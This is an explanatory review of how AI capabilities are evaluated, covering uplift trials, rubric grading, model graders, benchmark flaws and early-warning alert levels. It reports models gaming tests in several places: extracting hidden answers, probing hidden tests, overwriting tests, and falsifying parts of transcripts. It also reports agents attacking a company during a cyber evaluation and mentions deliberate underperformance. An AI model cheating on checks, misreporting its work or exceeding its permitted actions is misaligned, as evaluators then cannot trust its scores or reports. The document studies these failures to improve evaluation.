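Sometimes the missing contribution is much smaller. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best agent met 40.8% of the grading criteria across 20 tasks. The agents were good at interpreting past experiments but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints helped enough that Reilly and colleagues concluded the agents already had the relevant knowledge.

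However, the person giving the hint has to know what to say. An expert might be able to correct an agent's plan in one sentence, but a novice might not notice that the plan is wrong. How close a model is to being useful could therefore depend on who is using it.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone on five laboratory tasks. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use only the internet. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in mid-2025, and the companies' safety classifiers were off.

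The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. In the model group, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The researchers also defined a milestone for each task in advance. The table gives results for the core tasks and a separate measurement task. The success rates in the last three rows are derived from the published ratios and differences.

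| Task | Reached the milestone: models / internet only | Completed the task: models / internet only |
|---|---|---|
| First core task | 75.3% / 64.5% | 68.8% / 55.3% |
| Second core task | 28.6% / 23.7% | 15.6% / 18.4% |
| Third core task | 13.0% / 13.2% | 18.2% / 11.8% |
| Measurement task | 18.2% / 9.2% | 10.4% / 6.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The clearest benefit was on the first core task, which people with models completed about six days sooner on average.

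In the model group, more people completed the third core task than reached its milestone. The milestone was evidently not a necessary step, at least after the researchers lowered the standard for full success. They lowered it after the trial but before they knew which group each participant was in.

#### The estimate of 1.4 per task

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI models multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval for the core sequence happens to have the same upper limit, but it is for a different quantity.

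The researchers' estimate for the sequence of three core tasks is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying 1.42 by itself for each task would give 2.9. Models seemed to help less on some tasks than on others, and people who succeed at one task are more likely to succeed at the next, so the gains don't multiply as they would if the tasks were independent.

#### Progress through the steps

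Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps. At 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, a larger share of the model group got that far. The exception was the final step of the second core task.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the steps depend on each other. Anyone who reaches the fourth step has passed the third, so a lead at an early step can carry over to several later ones. Some steps are also very easy, such as reporting that one has started or requesting materials that may be wrong. In a second analysis that accounted for the order of the steps, the estimated probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

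### What the null result leaves open

Most novices in the trial did not complete the sequence in eight weeks even with these models, but the trial doesn't rule out some effect from them. Only nine people finished, and if two more in the model group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The confidence interval is consistent with models cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6, but a fivefold increase would be hard to reconcile with the results.

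Models may have helped people complete more of the steps, but that wouldn't show whether partial progress signals real risk. People with models may have been on their way to finishing and run out of time, or models may have helped with the easy steps and left everyone stuck at the same hard ones.

The second core task provides a little evidence for a bottleneck. In the model group, 12 of the 22 people who reached the milestone completed the task, compared with 14 of 18 in the internet group. The model group was ahead at the milestone but not at the end. But these numbers are small, and the comparison is no longer randomized because it includes only people who reached the milestone. If models helped some weaker participants get that far, they would probably have had more trouble with the rest of the task.

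The trial also left out some real obstacles, since participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous procedure. But participants may have underused the models. In the model group, 40% never uploaded an image to a model, and a more skilled user might have got better help. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

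#### A step the trial miscounted

People disagreed about why models had helped so little. Some thought the result confirmed that tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and can't easily get from text, is important. Others thought the mid-2025 models weren't good enough.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) used participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to re-examine one step of the second core task. At this step, participants chose which materials to use and how to combine them, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 people went on to complete the task, so the hands-on work seemed to be the main obstacle.

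But many participants requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 29 used materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, a rate of 41% rather than the 21% that the original count implies.

If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 people would have completed the task, roughly twice the actual number. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose wrongly may also have been worse at the laboratory work. Still, much of the difficulty appears to lie in making the right choice, which a better model could fix, rather than in the laboratory work, which requires practice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift, but confirming this would require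 running one.

### Rating each stage as if the earlier ones had succeeded

Nobody can ethically carry out a real attack to see whether it works, so in July 2026 Gupta and colleagues published an approach in which experts judge written plans. Their study covered four kinds of weapon and produced 527 usable sets of plans. Participants planned with or without an unreleased model, and those without it could use ordinary internet search. One group planned without the model and then revised their plans with it, which let the researchers separate help in creating a plan from help in improving one.

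Technical experts rated each stage for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. They had to assume that all earlier stages had succeeded, even if they had rated one as hopeless. They then estimated the chance that the whole plan would work.

Suppose a plan has four stages. The second has a 2% chance of success, and each of the others has an 80% chance if the stages before it succeed. The whole plan then has about a 1% chance, which rises to about 51% if someone else can reliably do the second stage. An expert who carried the early failure forward would give the last two stages very low scores, which would hide how good they are. Rating each stage separately shows how useful the plan might be to someone who can do the second stage, while the whole-plan rating includes the bottleneck.

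High ratings for the model's instruction did not guarantee a high rating for the whole plan. The table lists the chance for the whole plan as the lower of two averages, one of the technical experts' estimates and one of the operational experts' estimates.

| Type of plan | Share of ratings that called the model's instruction expert-level | Estimated chance that the whole plan would lead to delivery | Study's reliability threshold for that chance | Material uplift |
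|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 55% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 26% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | 17% | No |

The model's instruction was rated almost the same for chemical and radiological plans, but only the radiological plans met the study's test for material uplift, so good instruction was a poor guide to uplift. The reliability thresholds also differ greatly because they come from the success rates of known past plots and thefts. Some of those records are small. The radiological threshold, for example, is based on 3 successes in 42 plots.

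These results describe the model before Amazon added safeguards. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded their thresholds after that.

#### What the ratings assume

Experts have to imagine what a successful earlier stage would produce, but a stage can barely succeed and produce a result too poor for the next one to use. The experts also rate plans that nobody has carried out. This matters because participants in the laboratory trial could get instructions from models and still fail to finish. The experts also disagree with each other, which adds uncertainty.

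For most of the weapon types, Gupta and colleagues required participants to have some relevant education but excluded anyone with a completed degree in the field. They reason that experts could already plan an attack without a model. But an expert in one stage of an attack may know little about another, and the study's results don't cover such a person, who would benefit most from a model that does everything except the expert's own stage.

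Under the rule for material uplift, a model must substantially improve at least one measure at one stage, both when people create plans and when they revise them. A model that helps only with revision would not meet this rule, even if it made existing plans much more dangerous.

### Measuring uplift in people

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that AI safety research should focus on what people can do with a model that they couldn't do with existing tools. They recommend testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model, then calculating:

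*U* = performance with the model / performance without it

A ratio of 1 means the model adds nothing. The table applies this to the five-step model from earlier, assuming the person does each step with whichever of the two is better at it. The model's average credit is 72% in every row.

| What the person can do alone | Success without the model | Success with the model | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the fifth step, reliably | 0% | 66% | Infinite |
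| The fifth step reliably, the others 45% of the time | 4% | 66% | 16 |
| The fifth step reliably, the others 90% of the time | 66% | 66% | 1 |
| The first four steps reliably, but not the fifth | 0% | 0% | Undefined |

The model would score zero in every case if tested alone. Uplift is therefore the better measure for judging misuse, because it accounts for both the steps people can supply and the steps they could have done without the model.

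Vaccaro and colleagues divide the success rate with a model by the success rate without it, and treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has given someone a new ability. But the ratio would also be infinite if the chance of success rose from zero to one in a million, or if a small study had one lucky success in the model group and none in the other. Evaluators should report both success rates as well as their ratio.

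#### Uplift studies that use partial credit

Measuring uplift in people doesn't settle the dispute about partial credit if researchers still give partial credit when they score people's work. Of the nine earlier evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues list, only one measured whether people completed the task, and the others used scores or ratings. Where Vaccaro's team could calculate *U*, it ranged from 0.94 in a study of attack planning to 2.5 for Claude Opus 4 in one of Anthropic's tests.

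The relative increase in average partial credit can be very different from the relative increase in success rate. Suppose people complete each of the first four steps of a five-step task 45% of the time alone and 90% with a model. If nobody can do the fifth step, the model doubles their average credit, from 36% to 72%, but they never succeed. If they can all do the fifth step, average credit rises only 1.6-fold, from 56% to 92%, while their success rate rises 16-fold.

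Using full success as the outcome avoids this problem but requires large studies when success is rare. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend choosing the smallest increase that would matter, such as a fivefold one, and recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. They also want researchers to test whether the effect falls within a range they have defined as safe, instead of reporting "no significant difference". The laboratory trial would probably pass such a test if the smallest increase that mattered were fivefold, but not if it were twofold.

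Large human studies also take too long to repeat for every new model. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after the trial ended, and developers had released newer models by then. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using a formula to predict uplift from benchmark scores, and running human trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift is worrying. To fit that formula, researchers would need comparable results from many past trials, which they don't yet have. Hong and colleagues found that strong benchmark scores may overstate how much a model helps novices in a laboratory.

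## How reliable graded scores are and how they can be gamed

A graded score depends on evaluators' decisions as well as on what the model does. Evaluators choose the milestones, weight them and decide how to detect them. They also decide who grades the parts that a program can't check and how to combine several runs. A mistake in any of these decisions can look like a change in the model's ability.

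### Choosing and weighting the items

A rubric is a list of criteria for awarding credit. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, using rubrics with a total of 8,316 pass-fail items. The researchers spent several weeks writing each rubric with an author of the paper being replicated. An agent earns credit on some items if its code looks correct, on others if the code ran, and on others if its results match the paper's.

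A replication succeeds only if its results match the original paper's, but Starace and colleagues also graded other items so that scores would rise gradually. A cheaper version of the benchmark grades only the code items. OpenAI's o1 scored 43% on that version and 24% on the full benchmark. The correlation between its scores on the two versions was only 0.48, so the code-only score explained about a quarter of the variation in the full score.

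Starace and colleagues set the weights by hand, based on each item's importance, not its difficulty. Reasonable people could disagree about importance. For example, one evaluator might give most of the weight to code because writing it is most of the work, while another might give most of it to results because they are the point of a replication.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Code items passed | 60% | 35% |
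| Execution items passed | 20% | 30% |
| Result items passed | 5% | 20% |
| Score with weights of 60% code, 20% execution, 20% results | **41%** | 31% |
| Score with weights of 20% code, 20% execution, 60% results | 19% | **25%** |

If one agent had done better on all three types of item, it would have led under any weights. Besides publishing the score for each type, evaluators can report the weights at which the ranking changes. In this example, if execution stays at 20% of the total, Agent A leads whenever results count for less than 45%.

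### Credit for doing nothing

The program that detects success can be wrong even when the items and weights are sensible. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applies it to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had flaws in how they detected success, and seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the relevant ability or fail despite having it.

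One of the ten benchmarks, τ-bench, tests customer-service agents. Some customer requests are impossible to grant, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent passes those tasks if it leaves the records unchanged. An agent that returned only empty responses therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent built on GPT-4o.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
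| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing passes the impossible tasks | An empty agent scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer, software jobs | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | The tests vary too little | Scores about 31 points too high |
| WebArena, using websites | Loose text matching and an unchecked model grader | Scores 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
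| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | One agent's score 28 points too low |

The OSWorld error is the most worrying kind for a safety test, because a broken check can hide an ability that the model already has. Scores can also be too high. If an agent that does nothing gets 38%, a score of 40% is almost no evidence of ability, so evaluators should run such an agent and report its score too.

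Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in web applications. One check gave credit if a certain command appeared in a log, even if the command had never run, which inflated scores by 32.5%. Another gave credit for reaching a server that agents could contact through a shortcut in the test network. Closing the shortcut lowered success rates by 10%. Cybersecurity experts confirmed that the repairs reduced the overestimate by 33 percentage points overall.

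The problem goes well beyond these ten benchmarks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), another audit, found that a model with no relevant ability could often score at or near 100% by exploiting weaknesses in the test software.

### How well graders agree

Programs can't check everything, and expert time is expensive. Grading one PaperBench attempt can take a person tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues used an AI model instead. To test it, they graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared the verdicts using F1, a measure that penalises both wrongly passing an item and wrongly failing one. A perfect grader scores 1, and random guessing scored 0.49.

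OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.83 at about $66 per attempt, while the larger o1 scored 0.84 at $830. Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini, but they acknowledge that it is less accurate than an expert and can give different verdicts on the same attempt. They hadn't tested it on attempts designed to fool it.

An accuracy of 83% sounds high, but its effect depends on where the errors fall. Suppose a grader is right about 83% of the items an agent met and 83% of those it didn't. Then:

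measured score = 17% + 0.66 × true score

An agent that met no items would score 17%, and one that met 10% would score 24%. PaperBench's grader must have wrongly passed far fewer than 17% of items on weak attempts, since the lowest-scoring model averaged only 2.6%. This may be partly because an attempt with no script for running its code automatically gets zero on the execution and result items. Evaluators who want an early warning should measure a grader's accuracy on weak attempts separately, because those are the attempts they will be grading.

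#### Grading hazardous answers

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked a model grader on chemical and biological material from twelve commercial models. Three experts scored how well the models resisted repeated attempts to get dangerous help, and how usable the models' answers were when they complied. The experts agreed closely, with intraclass correlations of 0.91 for resistance and 0.85 for usability, where 1 is perfect agreement.

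The model grader ranked the responses roughly as the experts did, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.63. But on a 100-point scale, it scored resistance 23.8 points higher than the experts and usability 18.4 points higher, which made the models look harder to misuse and their answers more dangerous. Jin and colleagues use the grader only to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

An error of 18 points is more than twice the 8.6-point range of usability scores across models released over 41 months, so whether a model crosses a fixed danger threshold could depend on who grades it.

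A correlation alone wouldn't reveal this problem. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) points out that a grader that scored every case exactly one level too high would still have a perfect correlation of 1.0 with the experts. Evaluators could correct a constant error by subtracting it, but subtracting 18.4 points from every score would not be enough here. A constant error would leave the order of the scores unchanged, and a rank correlation of 0.63 shows that the order changed.

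#### Agreement on other expert work

Some model graders agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests how well AI agents plan experiments, the correlations between expert and model scores were 0.59 and 0.72, compared with 0.65 between experts.

How closely model graders agree with people depends heavily on the rubric. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five model graders with three people. When the criteria were verifiable, agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people. On two more subjective rubrics, it was 58% and 66% as high. This is a reason to ask graders whether a plan includes a particular step rather than how good the plan is.

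Agreement figures can also mislead, because two graders will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, a model grader agreed with experts on 79% of items, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.59. The gap between agreement and kappa can be much larger when nearly every item is a failure, as it will be for a weak model on a hard task. If two graders each pass 5% of items at random, they will agree on about 90% of all items, but their kappa will be zero.

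Different statistics can even lead to opposite conclusions about the same graders. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) had three experts answer multiple-choice questions about cancer research papers. At least two of the three agreed on 92% of the questions, but Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was only 0.34. Agreement between two of three experts is an easy standard to meet, and would be guaranteed if each question had only two possible answers.

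### Combining runs and graders

PaperBench compares people with o1 on three papers. The people scored 41.4% after 48 hours, and o1 scored 26.6%. However, the human score uses the best of three attempts at each paper, while o1's is an average. If attempts vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of three will be about 8 points above the average. The comparison therefore exaggerates people's lead, though they may still have been better.

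Scores also depend on the harness. On PaperBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% and o1 scored 13.2% with a simple harness. With a harness that stopped agents from finishing early and told them to work step by step, o1 scored 24.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 16.1%.

The rule for combining graders can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. In the Amazon-led study of weapons planning by Gupta and colleagues, technical experts put the average chance that a biological plan would cause mass casualties at 2.6%, while operational experts put it at 19.6%. The study used the lower average, which was below the 4% threshold, but the mean of the two would have been about 11%. The overall verdict would have stayed the same, because the biological plans also missed other criteria.

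The experts in this study disagreed far more than those who worked with Jin and colleagues. One likely reason is that predicting whether a plan would work is harder than scoring a text against a rubric. The two groups also had different expertise, so their averages may reflect different obstacles.

### When the model games the test

A model can raise its score by cheating on the test instead of doing the task. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

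| How METR treats the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every 129 days, that gap equals more than a year and a half of progress.

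The rule for scoring cheating can change a result a lot. Suppose a model attempts a long task six times, solving it honestly once, failing twice and cheating three times. Its success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 67% if cheating counts as success. If the model cheats only when it can't solve the task, 17% is the right estimate of its honest ability. If it would have solved the task as often on the runs where it cheated as on the others, 33% is right. The 67% measures how often it can get a passing score by any means.

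Discarding the runs also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far ahead of other models, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores OpenAI shared. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so rewording a task could change a model's measured horizon without changing its ability.

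In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked. In a test of hacking ability, such an attack is itself evidence of the capability, so an evaluator who records only a failed task would miss an important warning.

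A model may also underperform deliberately, which METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) considered unlikely for GPT-5 after an AI review of its reasoning.

### When people game the score

People can mislead without changing any data by choosing a metric, a weighting or a cut-off after seeing the results. A developer might want a dangerous capability to look low before a release and general progress to look high in an advertisement. On OSWorld 2.0, for example, the developer could truthfully report Claude Opus 4.8's score as 21% by counting only full completions, or as 55% by including partial credit.

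The effect can be large even when each metric is reasonable. Suppose a developer calculates five scores with the same true average and independent random errors of about 5 points each. If it publishes only the lowest, that score will be about 6 points too low on average. Scores from the same runs usually share some errors, so the real effect would probably be smaller.

Cut-offs allow the same kind of choice. Gupta and colleagues counted a model's instruction as expert-level for a type of weapon if raters judged it expert-level in at least 10% of ratings. The figure for biological plans was 19%, so the model met this cut-off but wouldn't have met one of 20%. The researchers specified their criteria in advance, so they couldn't change the cut-off afterwards, but this doesn't show that 10% was the right choice.

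A developer can also influence what outsiders publish. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information.

### Comparing the remedies

The easiest remedy is to report full success beside partial credit, since evaluators already have both numbers. But if the checks are faulty, both numbers will be wrong.

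**Fixed rubrics** stop evaluators from choosing items and weights to suit the results, and can make grading more consistent. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, replacing general ratings with a checklist fixed before grading raised the correlation between model graders from 0.35 to 0.82. Higher agreement doesn't show that the graders became more accurate, though. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric made model graders agree more with each other but not with people. Fixing a rubric also locks in any mistakes it contains. If evaluators find one, they should publish the scores under both the original and corrected rubrics.

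**Double grading** catches errors that one grader makes and another doesn't. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, at least two technical and two operational experts rated each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. The researchers added another expert if two scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale or by 30 percentage points on a likelihood. Two model graders would be much cheaper, but they may share a bias, such as the tendency to score too high that Jin and colleagues found. A good compromise is for experts to regrade a random sample. *Toward AI epidemiology* proposes that a model grader should agree with experts about as well as they agree with each other, and should meet a stricter standard in high-risk cases.

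**Transcript review** is the best way to find out how an agent got its score. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Cao, Driouich and Thomas in which 27% to 78% of reported successes reached the correct result but broke the required procedure. Recorded failures also need review, because broken tasks and faulty checks can cause them. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* audits 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks and separates these cases from real failures.

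Reviewing transcripts takes a lot of work, and the transcripts may be unreliable. In its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR had more than a thousand very long transcripts, so it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. It found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Evaluators should therefore keep a separate record of what happened on the computer where the agent can't reach it.

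**Held-out tasks**, which evaluators keep private, make it harder for a model to memorise the answers or for a developer to tune it to the test. Starace and colleagues keep a private set of PaperBench tasks, which is useful because the original code for nearly all the public ones is online and future models may learn it in training. Agents can also look for answers during a test. Starace and colleagues found that 10 of 646 runs had used banned sources, and scored those runs as zero.

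Keeping tasks private doesn't help if the agent can access the answers. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected file, but agents could replace the contents without the password. Private tasks are also harder for outsiders to check, so an independent auditor should inspect them for errors like those Zhu and colleagues found in public benchmarks.

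## Using graded scores as an early warning

An early warning is a measured sign that a capability is approaching a danger threshold while there is still time to act. Even a reliable graded score provides an early warning only if the developer has decided in advance at what score to act.

### Setting the alert level

To turn a graded score into an alert, a developer needs:

- a danger level, such as a success probability on some task
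- a forecast of when its models will reach that level, with an interval
- an estimate of how long it will take to prepare safeguards
- an alert level low enough that the forecast leaves that much time

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) gives 10% of attempts as an example of a danger level for a damaging cyberattack task.

The calculation is easiest in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because a steady rise in log-odds produces the S-shaped curve that success rates often follow. With both levels in log-odds:

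alert level = danger level − fastest plausible growth × (time between tests + time to prepare safeguards)

The time between tests matters because one model can score just below the alert level and its successor can go well past it before anyone tests again. The formula uses the fastest plausible growth because a forecast based on average growth would come too late about half the time.

### How a cheap signal could gain a year

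Suppose that the log-odds of success on a dangerous task rise by 2.3 every six months, which multiplies the odds by ten.

| Month | Log-odds | Success probability | Chance of any success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.9 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 6 | −4.6 | 1% | 18% |
| 12 | −2.3 | 9% | 85% |
| 18 | 0 | 50% | over 99.9% |

The developer sets the danger level at a 50% success probability, which is 0 in log-odds. It tests every six months and needs six months to prepare safeguards, so the alert level must be 12 months of growth below the danger level. At the expected growth rate of 2.3 every six months, the alert level is 0 − 2.3 × 2 = −4.6, or a 1% success probability. If growth could plausibly be 50% faster, the alert level falls to −6.9, or 0.1%. The forecast at month 0 is that the capability will reach the danger level in 18 months, or in 12 months if growth is 50% faster and 27 months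 if it is a third slower.

The developer would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a success at month 0. With 20 attempts, it will probably see no successes until month 12, six months before the model reaches the danger level. If the danger level were 10%, the developer would usually see its first success at about the time the model reached that level.

Suppose the developer also has a milestone score. On earlier models and similar tasks, this score rose by 10 points whenever the log-odds of success rose by 2.3, and a score of 20 corresponded to a 0.1% success probability. If the score is 20 at month 0, the developer gets its alert a year before the ordinary test would probably have shown a success. The score doesn't have to be very precise, because an error of 3 points changes the estimated odds by a factor of two but moves the forecast date by less than two months.

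The relationship between the score and the probability of success matters much more. If the dangerous task is easier for models than the tasks used to establish that relationship, a score of 20 might correspond to a 9% chance of success, and there is no extra year of warning. If the task is harder, the same score might correspond to a 0.001% chance, and the alert comes a year too soon.

Faster growth can also eliminate the extra warning time. If a new training method triples the growth rate just after month 0, success reaches 50% at month 6. The alert then leaves six months instead of 18, no more than the ordinary test would have given at the old pace. If growth triples one test earlier, when success is at 0.01%, the model already succeeds 9% of the time by the next test, and the developer has two months left before success reaches 50%.

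One response is to set an alert on the slope. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a threshold that a company crosses when its models improve at least five times as fast as a baseline rate, measured over at least three months. The proposal concerns AI speeding up a company's own progress, so the factor of five wasn't chosen for a case like this one. The tripling in the example wouldn't trigger it, and waiting three months to confirm a change would take half the remaining time.

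### How tests miss a crossing

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how test quality affects the chance of noticing that a model has crossed a threshold. They put danger on a single scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. Test sensitivity, *r*, is the rate at which tests detect danger at each point on the scale. If models have reached level *y*, and *r* is constant above the threshold, then:

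chance of having missed the crossing = exp(−*r* × (*y* − 5))

The table compares a set of tests with a sensitivity of 2 to one with a sensitivity of 0.5, once models have reached level 10. Both sensitivities are inferred from the published results.

| Where the tests are good | Chance of a miss, *r* = 2 | Chance of a miss, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Across the whole scale | below 0.1% | 8% |
| Only up to level 6, then *r* = 0.1 | 9% | 41% |

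Tests just above the threshold aren't enough if a model can move through that range quickly or get lucky there. When Bova and colleagues moved the threshold beyond the point where testing became weak, the chance of a miss rose above 80% for both sets.

The average delay before detection is 0.5 units of progress for the sensitive tests and 1.5 for the others. This average can be misleading because it includes only the crossings that the tests detect. For the less sensitive tests, it fell to 1.27 when testing above level 6 got worse, because they then missed most of the crossings they would otherwise have detected late.

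Bova and colleagues warn that evaluators learn less about the trend when they see only a few large jumps in capability. In the log-odds example, 20 attempts every six months give a 20% chance of seeing a success by month 9. Doubling each test to 40 attempts raises that chance to about 35%. Running 20 attempts every three months instead raises it to about 60% for roughly the same cost, because one of the extra tests falls at month 9, when success is more likely.

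They advise dividing the budget between tests near the danger threshold and tests near the current level of capability. Testing only at the threshold produces a series of zero scores that can be mistaken for evidence of safety, while testing only at the current level can miss a sudden rise. However, their model assumes that tests never give false positives, so it can't show how many more false alarms a more sensitive alert would cause.

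### The cost of false alarms

If a missed warning costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*, a developer minimises its expected cost by acting whenever the probability of danger is above:

*F* / (*F* + *M*)

The developer should act at a probability of about 5% when a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and at 33% when it is only twice as bad. The response to an alert therefore matters as much as the alert level. An alert that triggers more testing can be very sensitive, but one that stops a company's development needs stronger evidence.

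The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on practice among AI developers, accepts this reasoning, noting that developers may prefer to test too many models because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test. METR's example protocol for testing autonomous capabilities recommends conservative thresholds for the same reason. When a model crosses one, the developer should often pause and run better tests rather than going straight to expensive safeguards. METR aimed for a protocol that takes under a month and costs less than $2 million, which roughly indicates the time and money a false alarm of this kind would take.

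False alarms can still outnumber real ones. Suppose 5 of 100 models are approaching a danger level, and an alert catches 90% of them but goes off for 10% of the others. It will produce about 14 alerts, of which 9 or 10 are false. Bova and colleagues worry that people working to a deadline will dismiss early warnings as false positives, which would be easier to do if most earlier alerts had been false.

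#### An experiment that counted false alarms

In the preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) measured both warning time and false alarms. Thirty tiny language models learned to continue repeated sequences, training with the same settings but different random seeds. Before each model could continue the sequences, it formed a component that let it look back at the previous token. Howe used the formation of this component as the warning signal and checked how well its timing predicted when the ability would appear.

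The signal ranked the models almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98, and gave a median warning of 975 training steps, about 15% of the run. Loss ranked them equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning. Partial success at the task also rose before the jump but was almost uncorrelated with when the jump came (−0.03), so a graded score can rise before full success and still be useless for predicting when it will happen.

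To count false alarms, Howe trained models that could never gain the ability. None of the ten trained on a simple artificial language set off the alarm, but all ten did in a language where looking back at the previous token was useful for another reason. Requiring the component and partial success to appear together removed all the false alarms, and the median warning on models that did learn the ability was 1,900 steps. However, zero false alarms in ten models is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 26%.

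The forecast that the ability would appear 975 training steps after the signal worked on two new setups. It failed when Howe halved the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment), which made the gap between signal and ability 2.3 times longer. A proportional rule did better, because the signal typically appeared 84% of the way to the ability, whatever the settings. These results cover one simple ability whose internal workings researchers already understood, so they are weak evidence that graded scores can give early warning of hacking or biology capabilities.

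### Published rules on leading indicators

The Frontier Model Forum describes "leading indicators", mostly perplexity and benchmark scores, that developers can monitor during training. A large jump in a risky area may call for immediate investigation and fuller testing. Some developers have also begun to explore giving partial credit as an earlier signal. The Forum's report doesn't include a score that should trigger investigation or fuller testing, and the Forum cautions that nobody can yet reliably translate benchmark gains into real-world capability.

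METR's protocol, from March 2024, does give a number. It sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, averages the success rates at each level and adds up the averages to get *L*. Then:

horizon in hours = 4^*L* / 60

A model that succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels, and on none at the last two, has an *L* of 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. METR thought that a model with a horizon under one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe from autonomous action, even after a fourfold increase in scale. If the 95% confidence interval includes the threshold, the developer must run more tests or treat the model as having crossed it.

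METR chose a continuous score so that developers could forecast it and measure their safety margin. It rejected the rule "succeeds at least once" because the result varies too much between tests, and because a developer could repeat the test until it got the result it wanted. But a score based on average success barely changes when a model starts to succeed occasionally. If a model's success rate at one level rises from 0.1% to 1%, its horizon grows by only about 1%. METR concedes that an ideal score would give more weight to a rise from 0% to 10% than to one from 70% to 80%.

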